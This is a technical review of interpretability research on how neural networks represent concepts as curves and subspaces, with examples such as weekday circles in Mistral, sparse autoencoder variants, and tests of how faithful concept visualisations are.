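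In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century each showed a circle in calendar order. When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two scores, weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Combining the scores differently put months 105th. The ranking narrows the search, but someone still has to look at the plots. In Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found only weekdays and months. They don't know whether such features are rare, mostly have more than two dimensions, or are missed by the clustering.

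### From a group of entries to a plot

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Group the dictionary entries.
2. Run many texts through the network and the SAE, then rebuild each activation from the chosen group G alone: h = Σᵢ∈G zᵢdᵢ. Leave out activations for which no entry in the group is active.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt vectors and plot several pairs of components.
4. Colour each point by a known variable, such as the weekday named in the text.
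5. Move an activation along the curve inside the network and record how the output changes.

The third step needs several pairs of components because the first component often measures only how strongly the group is active. The circles for weekdays and months usually appeared in the second and third components, and Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as closer to a cone. The first three steps don't use the colours added in the fourth, so if the colours appear in calendar order, that is evidence of how the activations are arranged.

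As an alternative to rebuilding activations from active entries in the second step, Bhalla and colleagues projected the original activations onto the span of the group's directions. This reproduced the continuous shape better for weekdays and colours, with three entries each. An inactive entry adds nothing to a rebuilt vector, even if the activation extends some way along its direction. However, a projection also picks up parts of any other concept that isn't perpendicular to the group.

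For the last step, Bhalla and colleagues divided a variable such as temperature into five to ten ranges and averaged the activations in each. They placed five to ten evenly spaced points between neighbouring averages. They then moved the activation of a fixed prompt to each point in turn and recorded the model's probabilities for words from "freezing" to "burning", which changed smoothly along the path.

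Short steps keep the path close to the curve. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. The activation there has the correct angle for a time between Tuesday and Wednesday, but less than a quarter of the usual strength. If the output breaks down at that point, an analyst can't tell whether the model doesn't use the circle or the path left it.

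### Adding weekdays with angles

If the weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are 360 ÷ 7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. With Monday at 0 degrees, Friday is at 205.7. To find the day four days after Friday, we turn by another 205.7 degrees and reach 411.4, which is the same as 51.4, or Tuesday. On a number line, Friday would be 4 and the sum would be 8, so the model would also have to subtract 7 when a sum goes past the end of the week.

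A network can add the angles without ever representing them as numbers, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For Friday and four days, all the cosines on the right are −0.90 and all the sines are −0.43. The results are 0.62 and 0.78, the coordinates of Tuesday. The network can then score each day by the dot product of its position with this point. Tuesday gets 1, Monday and Wednesday get 0.62, and the other days get negative scores. Earlier research found calculations of this kind in small networks trained only on such sums.

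Engels and colleagues tested whether general language models use their circles for prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143.

The researchers then changed the starting day represented in the network's activations. They took the first five principal components of the activations at the names of the days and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a circle. They replaced one day's position with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If a prompt asks for two days from Monday and the researchers move the point to Thursday, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

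In the early layers, this had nearly as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually had more effect than replacing all five components, but the comparison is uneven because Engels and colleagues replaced those components without changing the rest of the activation, which could still carry information about the original day.

They also tried the plane found by clustering SAE entries in the eighth layer of Mistral. They measured success as the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a negative value means the intervention worked. The SAE plane averaged −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted to the first five components. When they applied both circles two layers earlier, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the other circle gave 0.03. This is strong evidence for the SAE plane, because the clustering used no information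 about the task.

The researchers also moved the activation to a grid of points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. When they plotted phrases such as "very late on Monday", these fell between Monday and Tuesday, as expected if the circle represents time continuously.

How Mistral produces the answer is less clear. At the position where it gives the answer, the main components show no circle. When Engels and colleagues subtracted everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days, what remained formed a clear circle ordered by answer. Adding angles would produce this pattern, but Mistral's errors suggest a less exact method. It was right on all 14 questions about one or two days and wrong on all seven about seven days. If it were adding angles exactly, seven days would be easy, because a full turn leads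 back to the starting day.

### Circles that a model may not use

GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months, but it answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, about as many as by guessing. Its circles may help with something else, but a reader who saw only the plots might wrongly infer that GPT-2 can answer these questions. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U shape in GPT-2. That shape turned out to have no causal role.

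A PCA plot can show a circle even when the points don't lie in a plane. Suppose a network has 12 perpendicular directions, one for each month, and each month activates its own direction at strength 1 and those of the two neighbouring months at 0.5. The first two principal components show a perfect circle of months but account for only half the variance. January is equally far from April and July in the full space, but on the plot July looks about 40 per cent further away than April. If later layers read each direction separately, the network uses the months' 12 overlapping labels rather than the circle.

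Analysts should therefore report how much variance a plot covers and how many plots they looked at. Seven weekdays placed at random around a circle have a 1 in 360 chance of being in the right order, in either direction. If an analyst looked at several plots for each of hundreds of groups, and many of those groups contained weekdays, the chance of seeing this order at least once would not be negligible. For 12 months, the chance per plot is about 1 in 20 million, so a complete circle of months needs much less justification.

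### Shapes broken up among many entries

An SAE could represent a curve with only a few entries that together span the curve's subspace and are active at every point. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture and contrast it with shattering and dilution. In shattering, each entry is active on its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many entries overlap, and no small group of them can rebuild the curve.

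Researchers first trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial 128-dimensional activations, which combined a few of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four entries at a time. The shapes shattered when the SAEs could use fewer entries and became diluted when they could use more.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 or 16 times as many entries as the layer has units, and kept those that explained over 85 per cent of the variance. For each known manifold, they added entries one by one, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only after they had added many more entries than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs dilute the manifolds, spreading each across more entries than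 its dimensions require.

For example, some entries for years were active for years with a particular final digit, and others for a particular decade. Prototypes for an entry of the first kind would suggest a concept like "years ending in 3" but wouldn't show that it belongs to an ordered sequence. Bhalla and colleagues argue that splitting a curve across entries also explains why steering a model with a single entry often works badly, since raising one entry pushes the activation off the curve.

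The findings also count against grouping entries by cosine similarity, because entries for different parts of a manifold need not have similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which entries are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if entry i is active and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ )

The term hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between entries i and j after controlling for all other entries. It is positive for entries that tend to be active together and negative for entries that exclude each other, as "Monday" and "Thursday" might. Either sign can indicate a shared manifold, so the method groups entries by the absolute value of the coupling.

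In a test with three entries each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three groups, while cosine similarity did not. But the test used only nine entries, chosen with the help of labels, and Engels and colleagues did find their circles using cosine similarity. On a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group that seems to order scientific statements by how uncertain their measurements are, though this interpretation is still a hypothesis.

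### Learning blocks instead of single directions

Grouping entries after training is a repair. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, instead train a model whose basic unit is a block of several directions. Their block-sparse featurizer rebuilds an activation as

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

where D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g is a short list of coordinates within that block. Only a few blocks may be active at once. The model chooses them by the length |z_g| alone, so inside an active block every position is equally acceptable. Coordinates can be negative, because two directions with only non-negative coordinates would cover just a quarter of a plane.

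Fel and colleagues built three versions. The first keeps the k longest blocks and sets the others to zero. The second does the same, but also requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular and uses the same directions to read and rebuild the activation. The third shortens every block by a fixed amount θ and drops those that reach zero. With θ = 1, a block at (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to length 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), which points the same way.

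A block-sparse featurizer differs from the subspace clustering in MCD mainly in how it learns the subspaces. Clustering assigns each feature vector to a single group, whereas a block-sparse featurizer can represent one vector with several blocks from the start, which suits a cell that shows a red, striped and brightly lit surface.

To display a block, Fel and colleagues mark where in the picture it is active and use colour to show the position within the block. They then run PCA on the block's contributions, z_g D_g, and plot these in the same colours. In a picture of a rabbit, an ordinary SAE had one entry for the ears and another for the face, and each could show only how active it was. A "face" block showed the nose and eyes in different colours, because they occupy different regions of the block. Colour is practical here because the blocks are small. The concepts they found typically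 had two to four dimensions, far fewer than MCD's subspaces in ResNet50.

On artificial mixtures of known shapes, single blocks explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of the shape they matched, compared with 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE. If each SAE entry counts as a block, part of this gap comes from the test itself, because one direction can explain at most half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle.

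The evidence from real networks doesn't have that problem. In DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, Fel and colleagues measured how much information is needed to describe the activations to a given accuracy. All three versions needed less than SAEs. They also found blocks for lighting and shadows. In InceptionV1, they report that a well-known set of units, each detecting curves at a different orientation, reads from one continuous manifold. In SDXL, an image generator, moving along a manifold changed the picture in an interpretable way.

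A block is only a flat subspace, and the method's derivation assumes that positions are spread evenly through a ball rather than along a curve. The evidence for a curve therefore comes from the plot of the contributions, which is open to the same doubts as any other projection.

### Entries that respond to a whole ring

An ordinary SAE entry responds to one side of a boundary, so it can't be equally active all the way around a ring. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace it with a weighted sum of squared projections:

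z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The directions v₁, v₂ and so on are perpendicular. If there are two directions and both weights are 1, z is the squared length of the activation's projection onto a plane. On a ring of radius 2 in that plane, z is 4 at every position, so one entry can respond to weekdays in general. If the second weight is −1, z is high for activations that are strong along v₁ and weak along v₂. The boundary of the region where such an entry is active can be an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid instead of a flat surface.

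Like the length of a concept part, z doesn't show where on the ring a point lies. To show this position, Dooms and colleagues plot the activations projected onto three of the directions in the sum. They can calculate these directions from the autoencoder's weights without running any text. In Qwen 3.5, one entry was active on years. Another was positive for "for example" and "for instance" but negative for "for" in other phrases. They picked these examples by hand, but they also report that combining squares in this way reduced the error in rebuilding language models' activations.

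Dooms and colleagues also prove that squared entries are far more selective than ordinary ones. For random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions, (w · x)² exceeds 0.5 about 10⁵⁶ times less often than w · x does. The difference comes from a stricter threshold, because the square exceeds 0.5 only if w · x is above 0.71 or below −0.71. An ordinary entry with a threshold of 0.71 would be even more selective, because it would respond only to values above 0.71.

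Different versions of the bilinear autoencoder learned different entries but recovered the same subspaces. Similarly, when Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs, the directions of individual entries matched poorly, but the positions that the SAEs assigned to points on a given manifold agreed closely. Both results favour interpreting the shape rather than the individual entries.

### The case for single directions

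Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In their theory, every representation is a sum of a few single directions, or atoms, each with a non-negative strength. They prove that if inputs activate the atoms in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary is as efficient. Any smaller dictionary that describes the representations exactly needs at least twice as many active entries for some inputs.

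They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms should still recover the most common ones, as long as it can use the right number of entries at a time. They attribute the apparent instability of SAEs to small dictionaries merging atoms that often occur together.

To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn passages into vectors. About 70 per cent of the entries in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their entries, while PCA directions shared at most 15 per cent. An entry for words beginning with "a" split into narrower ones as the SAE grew, then reappeared in the largest SAEs.

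They then rebuilt two curved shapes from the activations of individual entries. For the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31", they kept only the activations of 12 month-related entries and ran PCA on these 12 numbers. For 374 vivid colours, written as web colour codes, they kept eight entries. Both plots showed structure similar to that of the full vectors. The plots did not use the entries' directions, so the shapes must come from how the activations overlap, as in the example with 12 perpendicular months.

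This shows that a curved plot is compatible with single directions. It doesn't show that the curve is unimportant, or that the network uses the 12 entries instead. Peng and colleagues chose the entries and filtered the colours by exploratory inspection, and they plotted the shapes for only one of the two models. The plots resemble what Bhalla and colleagues describe, a curve covered by overlapping local entries. The dispute is over whether those entries are fixed parts of the representation or an arbitrary way of dividing the curve.

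### Observations that would separate the two accounts

The accounts make different predictions about the entries that cover one ring:

| Test | If the curve is the basic unit | If single directions are the basic units |
|---|---|---|
| Train another SAE on the same model | Entries move to other positions on the same ring | Most entries return to the same positions |
| Make the SAE larger | Entries become narrower | Broad entries remain and narrower ones join them |
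| Count the dimensions that the entries' directions span | Two or three, however many entries there are | About one for each entry |
| Activate two opposite values equally | They cancel, leaving no clear value | The network can read both values |

Peng and colleagues' figure of 70 per cent is relevant to the first two tests, but it covers all kinds of entries, and those on curves could be among the 30 per cent without a match. Temperature or hue would also be a better test case than months, which have names and sharp boundaries that would keep the entries in the same places on either account. Bhalla and colleagues found poorly matched directions, which suggests the opposite, but they compared different kinds of SAE with at most 65,536 entries. Peng and colleagues could reply that these SAEs were too small or used the wrong number of active entries.

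For the third test, Peng and colleagues measured the angles between entries for words that begin with "a" followed by various second letters. As they expected, the median cosine fell from 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 entries to 0.01 in the largest SAE. For comparison, neighbours among 12 entries spaced evenly around a flat ring would have a cosine of 0.87. But the largest SAE could also use twice as many entries at a time, and there is no obvious reason for initial letters to form a ring.

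The type of representation may also matter. A vector for a whole passage can include both January and July, which gives the varied combinations that the uniqueness proof requires, but an activation at the single word "Monday" rarely has to represent Thursday too. Single directions could therefore describe passage vectors better, while curves could better describe activations at individual words. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on activations inside language models next.

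The intervention by Engels and colleagues is the most direct evidence so far on whether Mistral represents weekdays as a ring. Changing two coordinates of the activation altered the answer almost as much as changing the whole activation did. This favours the ring, because seven independent directions would not fit into two coordinates without loss. It is not conclusive, because a network that reads seven separate directions could still identify the right day from the part of each that lies in the plane. A sharper test would be to activate Monday and Thursday together and check whether Mistral can still recover both.

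## Testing a visualisation

A concept map is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. An unfaithful map can still look convincing, so researchers test faithfulness by removing parts of the image and running the network again. Subtracting the concept's part of the activations at the final layer would be a circular test, because it lowers the class score by exactly the concept's relevance, even if the analyst picked the subspace at random.

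### Deleting and inserting concepts

Concept deletion goes through the following steps for each image:

1. Turn the concept activation maps into masks by assigning each position to the concept with the longest part there.
2. Rank the concepts by their relevance to the class in this image.
3. Remove the pixels of the top-ranked concept, fill the gap and check whether the network still predicts the right class.
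4. Remove the next concept as well, and continue down the ranking.

Averaging over many images gives a curve of accuracy against the share of pixels removed. If the relevances are right, accuracy should fall quickly. Concept insertion starts from an empty image and restores the concepts in the same order, so accuracy should rise quickly.

Deletion favours concepts that the prediction needs, while insertion favours concepts that are enough by themselves, so the two tests can give different results. Suppose a network can recognise a police van from either its blue lights or its livery. Deleting the lights changes nothing, because the livery is still there, but inserting the lights alone restores the prediction. If the network needs both, deleting either one destroys the prediction, but inserting only one doesn't restore it.

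Both tests also depend on how the analyst fills the gaps. Vielhaben and colleagues use a classical inpainting algorithm, which extends the surrounding picture into the gap, because grey patches would make the image unlike anything the network normally processes. They avoid insertion because it begins with images that are nearly all gap, which a simple algorithm can't fill realistically.

Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a method can get the steepest possible drop in accuracy on a deletion test by treating the whole object as one concept, because deleting that concept removes the whole object. The analyst learns no more from such a concept than from an ordinary heatmap. Vielhaben and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of pixels removed, which at least takes the concept's size into account. The analyst also has to check whether accuracy keeps falling after the first deletion,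 as it should with a useful set of concepts.

Another weakness is that removing pixels removes everything the network detects there. If part of a van expresses "livery" strongly and "windows" almost as strongly, the mask assigns the whole area to "livery", and deleting that area removes both. The test can confirm that a concept's map marks places that matter, but it gives weaker evidence about which concept matters there. Like the maps, the test also ignores positions within a subspace.

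### Deletion results for MCD and HU-MCD

Vielhaben and colleagues ran the deletion test on the same ten ImageNet classes, ResNet50 and sets of concepts as in their comparison of clustering methods. For the versions with perpendicular concepts, which include PCA, accuracy stopped falling after the first deletion. Among the other methods, accuracy fell most steeply for MCD with subspace clustering, ahead of MCD with k-means and ACE, an older method that clusters cropped image segments.

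Vielhaben and colleagues take the stall as further evidence that perpendicular concepts are poorly suited to related features. This result, like their others on this point, may not apply to methods such as DRSA, which adjust all their subspaces together.

The comparison among the remaining methods is less reliable. To average each method's results over classes, Vielhaben and colleagues deleted only as many concepts as the method found in the class with the fewest. The k-means version averaged 2.7 concepts per class, so its curve can include at most two deletions, while the curve for subspace clustering can include at most four. ACE was also at a disadvantage because it doesn't measure how relevant a concept is to an individual image. Vielhaben and colleagues instead ranked its concepts by TCAV score, which gives the same order for every image of a class.

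Grobrügge and colleagues later ran both deletion and insertion tests on the same ten classes, using 50 validation images from each. HU-MCD, which applies MCD's subspaces to image segments, did better than MCD and ACE in the deletion test. In the insertion test, its accuracy was about the same as MCD's or better, while ACE did little better than a random baseline.

HU-MCD's advantage could come from its masks, which follow the edges of objects more closely than MCD's. Deleting the same number of pixels then removes more of a wheel and less of the road, even if the two methods have found equally good subspaces. Grobrügge and colleagues compared the complete methods. A fairer comparison of the subspaces would give both methods the same segments and change only the subspaces and their relevances.

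### Patch-flipping

Patch-flipping tests a heatmap directly, without assigning each position to a single concept. Chormai and colleagues divide an image into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide, and rank them by their relevance in the heatmap. They remove the patches from most to least relevant, in growing batches, and fill each gap from its surroundings. After each batch, they record the class score, counting a negative score as zero. The final result is the area under the curve of these scores:

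AUPC = Σₜ wₜ (fₜ₋₁ + fₜ) ÷ 2

Here fₜ is the class score after batch t, and wₜ is the fraction of patches in that batch. If a score of 10 falls to 4 after half the patches and to 0 after the rest, the area is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5. If it falls only to 8 after the first half and then to 0, the area is 6.5. A smaller area means that the heatmap ranked the important patches higher.

Chormai and colleagues test a subspace using a heatmap of only the relevance that passes through it. The table gives their results for single directions, averaged over 50 ImageNet classes, with relevance computed by LRP. PRCA chooses its direction by relevance to the class, while PCA uses only the activations.

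| Heatmap | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|
| PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 |
| Most relevant single unit | 7.67 | 4.55 |
| PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 |
| No projection (ordinary heatmap) | 5.97 | 3.75 |

PRCA had the lowest area of the four directions in both networks, and in all six combinations of network and attribution method that Chormai and colleagues tried. In VGG16, it also did best when they compared larger subspaces of equal size. PCA did worse than a random direction in NFNet-F0. This fits their separate measurement that the PCA direction had negative relevance to the class on average. A heatmap of that direction can rank patches highly that do little to support the class.

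PRCA's advantage over the ordinary heatmap in VGG16, which Chormai and colleagues cite as evidence that PRCA filters out inhibitory signals, is harder to interpret. PRCA beat the ordinary heatmap in only two of the six combinations, both of which used LRP on a version of VGG16. In one of those, the difference was 0.07, well within the error bars. The evidence for filtering therefore comes from only one kind of network and one attribution method.

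### How much of the gain comes from the concepts

DRSA divides the activation space into several subspaces, each with its own heatmap. To test these heatmaps together, Chormai and colleagues rank the image patches separately for each subspace, then remove the next patch in each ranking at every step. For a basketball picture, the first step might remove a patch of the ball, one of a face, one of a shirt and one of the court. If all four heatmaps were the same, the rankings would be too, and dividing the relevance would gain nothing.

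The next table compares DRSA with random subspaces of the same size and with DSA, a version that ignores the model's response. DSA uses the activations themselves in place of the context vector, which describes how the class score depends on each unit. Each method uses four subspaces. The last column, calculated from the areas, shows the improvement from using random subspaces as a share of the improvement from using DRSA.

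| Network and attribution method | No division | Random | DSA | DRSA | Random's share of DRSA's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, LRP | 5.97 | 4.07 | 3.20 | 2.81 | 60% |
| VGG16 (second version), LRP | 4.98 | 3.47 | 2.80 | 2.53 | 62% |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 3.39 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 20% |
| VGG16, Shapley | 5.54 | 2.96 | 2.76 | 2.52 | 85% |
| VGG16 (second version), Shapley | 5.20 | 2.78 | 2.64 | 2.45 | 88% |
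| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 3.23 | 2.40 | 2.16 | 26% |

Random subspaces account for most of the improvement in VGG16, although there is no reason to expect them to correspond to concepts. The test itself may be part of the reason, because four different rankings remove more patches per step than one and may break up an object more thoroughly than a single ranking that starts with one area. The difference between DRSA and random subspaces, 1.26 in the first row, is therefore a better measure of what DRSA has found than the full improvement of 3.16.

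The comparison with DSA isolates the benefit of using relevance to choose the subspaces. DRSA's area is lower in five of the six rows, by 0.19 to 0.39, but the two methods tie in NFNet-F0. DRSA also did better in most of the further tests on VGG16, which covered three layers and used 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces. Using relevance therefore seems to help in VGG16, although grouping the activations without it already gives most of the improvement.

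Chormai and colleagues also measure how far the heatmaps overlap, using a score called separability:

separability = Σₚ maxₖ Rₚₖ − maxₖ Σₚ Rₚₖ

Rₚₖ is the relevance of pixel or patch p through concept k. With two patches and two concepts, the score is 6 − 3 = 3 if each concept has a relevance of 3 on a different patch and 0 on the other. The score is 3 − 3 = 0 if each concept has a relevance of 1.5 on both patches. In NFNet-F0, the average score was 1.94 for DRSA and 1.13 for DSA, so DRSA's heatmaps were more distinct even though the two methods did not differ in the patch-flipping test.

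The tie in patch-flipping is stronger evidence than the separability result, because patch-flipping changes the image and runs the network again. Separability is calculated from the heatmaps alone, and DRSA optimises its subspaces for strong, balanced relevance, which makes high separability more likely.

### Whether people can tell the concepts apart

A visualisation can pass these tests and still be of little use to a reader. Grobrügge and colleagues examined this by studying how well people match highlighted areas to concepts. Each of the 41 participants answered 15 questions, five for each of three methods, choosing among five groups of prototypes. Participants also marked which groups showed a recognisable concept and described each one in one or two words.

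| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable, with a description not used for another concept in the question | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

With 205 questions per method, the percentages correspond to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers, so HU-MCD's lead is far too large to be due to chance. But participants could choose up to three groups, or none, and someone who always picked three at random would include the right one 60 per cent of the time. Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which raises the averages.

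The descriptions people gave explain MCD's low score better than the share of recognisable concepts does. Descriptions of two different MCD concepts were almost as similar (0.38) as different people's descriptions of the same concept (0.41). People could often see, for example, that a group of pictures showed part of a car, but not say how it differed from the next group. Subspaces may separate parts of the network's computation that look nearly alike to people. If so, a faithful set of concepts would be hard for people to interpret.

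HU-MCD also uses subspaces and had the best results, so the study doesn't show that subspaces are harder to understand than single directions. The way the study displayed MCD's concepts may have made them look more alike than they are. Prototypes chosen by length can come from different positions in a subspace, so a group may lack a common theme. Grobrügge and colleagues also set MCD to find at least five concepts for every class, so that each question could offer five groups. For classes where MCD would normally have found fewer, this may have split some concepts into similar pieces.

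The HU-MCD paper attributes the method's clearer concepts to the Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines that people had drawn. That is plausible, but it would mean that some of the clarity comes from a second network. A neatly outlined frog's eye is easy to match to other frogs' eyes even if the classifier doesn't use eyes. Segments alone don't guarantee clear concepts. ACE also uses them and reached only 43 per cent, though its segments come from a simpler algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels.

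The three methods differ in how they segment images, pass the segments to the classifier and group the results, so the study can't separate the effects of these differences. A useful control, which the study didn't include, would be to cluster the same Segment Anything segments using features from an untrained classifier. If people matched those groups almost as well, most of HU-MCD's advantage would come from the segmentation.

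### Planted concepts

Nobody knows the true concept subspaces of an ordinary classifier, but researchers can train a network with a concept at a location fixed in advance, then check whether a method finds it. Earlier sections described tests on artificial activations made from known shapes. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead fix the locations of concepts in small networks that learn to process colours.

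Each network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input is a colour given as amounts of red, green and blue, and the compressed version is a vector z of length 1 with four coordinates. During training, Fraser and Wielopolski add two penalties:

red: 1 − z · v, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0)
vivid colours: z₃² + z₄²

The first penalty pulls colours labelled "red" towards the first axis. The second pulls colours labelled "vibrant" into the plane of the first two axes. A vivid colour at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has no penalty, while one at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 0.5. The second penalty is the same at every point in the plane, so it doesn't affect how the network arranges the hues there. The vivid colours formed a colour wheel, with red on the first axis, in all 60 training runs. This took only about 83 "red" labels and 108 "vibrant" labels among 96,064 training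 samples.

Fraser and Wielopolski then remove red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of z that points towards red. Weight ablation permanently disconnects the first coordinate by setting its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. They measure the damage as the mean squared error of the rebuilt colour, with each colour channel running from 0 to 1. Rebuilding pure red as mid-grey gives an error of 0.25, and rebuilding it as a random colour gives 0.33 on average.

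| Colour | Added error from suppression | Added error from weight ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey or white | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cyan lies opposite red on the wheel, so the network represents it with negative values of the first coordinate. Disconnecting that coordinate destroys both colours, while suppression acts only on its positive side. An analyst who knew only about the "red" direction and tested only red inputs would miss the damage to cyan. So when analysts remove one value of a concept from a subspace, it makes sense to plot the damage for every other value.

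To remove red alone by weight ablation, Fraser and Wielopolski trained networks with a fifth coordinate and an extra penalty that kept other colours away from red's axis. In the most selective of the best-performing networks, ablation then added 0.34 to the error for red and nothing for cyan. Over all 60 runs, the effect of ablation was less predictable than that of suppression. In a regression, a colour's similarity to red explained an average of 0.86 of the variance in error for ablation (with a spread of 0.15) and 0.95 for suppression (with a spread of 0.02).

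Both interventions target red's direction, so they don't test the hue plane as a whole. Fraser and Wielopolski also don't use the networks to evaluate visualisation methods, although the networks would suit that purpose. An analyst could run a subspace-finding method without the plane's location as input, then compare the subspace it finds with the plane by principal angles and number of dimensions. If the analyst then plotted the concept parts, their length should increase with vividness and their angle should follow hue.

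A method that failed such a test on the colour networks would be hard to trust on ResNet50, but one that succeeded might still fail there. In the colour networks, the planted plane lines up with the network's own axes, and the whole compressed space has four or five dimensions. The last grid layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 dimensions, and training does nothing to keep its concepts apart.

### Controls for several dimensions

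A subspace needs some controls that a single direction doesn't. The table lists four and records which of them the main studies ran.

| Control | MCD | HU-MCD | PRCA and DRSA | Planted colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal size | No | No | Yes | No |
| Same concept cut to one direction | Maps only, in the earlier version | No | PRCA only | No |
| Repeated runs | No | No | DRSA: three runs, best one kept | 60 runs |
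| Movement within the subspace | No | No | No | Only away from red |

Comparing a concept's subspace with a random one of equal size shows how much of a result comes from the number of dimensions. Projecting a vector onto a random subspace with half of a layer's dimensions keeps, on average, half of the vector's squared length, so maps made from a random subspace may look meaningful. Chormai and colleagues average their random results over three draws. Grobrügge and colleagues plot a random baseline in their deletion and insertion tests but don't describe it as a set of random subspaces, so it can't replace this control.

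Reducing a concept to its first direction shows whether the other dimensions contribute. Comparing MCD with PCA doesn't show this, because PCA finds different concepts. An analyst should test the same subspace with one direction, then two, and so on, to see where the result stops improving. Chormai and colleagues did this for PRCA. For DRSA, they varied the number of subspaces from 2 to 16 in a layer of 512 units, so each subspace had at least 32 dimensions. The analyst needs images that cover the concept's full range, as when choosing how many dimensions to keep.

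Repeated runs show whether a method finds the same subspace from different starting points or different samples of images. The analyst should compare subspaces by principal angles rather than direction by direction, because different directions can span the same subspace. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the same plane as (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees, but the principal angles between the two planes are zero. Keeping the best of three runs, as Chormai and colleagues do for DRSA, helps find a good solution but doesn't show how much the three solutions differ.

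Moving the concept part within the subspace is the only one of the four controls that tests the effect of position. The analyst changes the direction of the concept part, keeps its length fixed and checks whether the output changes to match. At the final layer, the change in the class score follows from the relevance formula, so the test is informative only at an earlier layer or if the analyst also generates an image to see what has changed.

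The experiment that moved weekdays around a circle in Mistral is the clearest example of such a test. Fraser and Wielopolski come close to one with repulsion, a steering method that rotates z away from red without changing its length. One of their settings leaves no colour within 60 degrees of red, so a vivid orange 30 degrees away moves further round the wheel and should be rebuilt as a neighbouring hue. For a vivid colour, this rotation stays within the hue plane. A full test would move each hue to every other position on the wheel and check the colour the network rebuilds.
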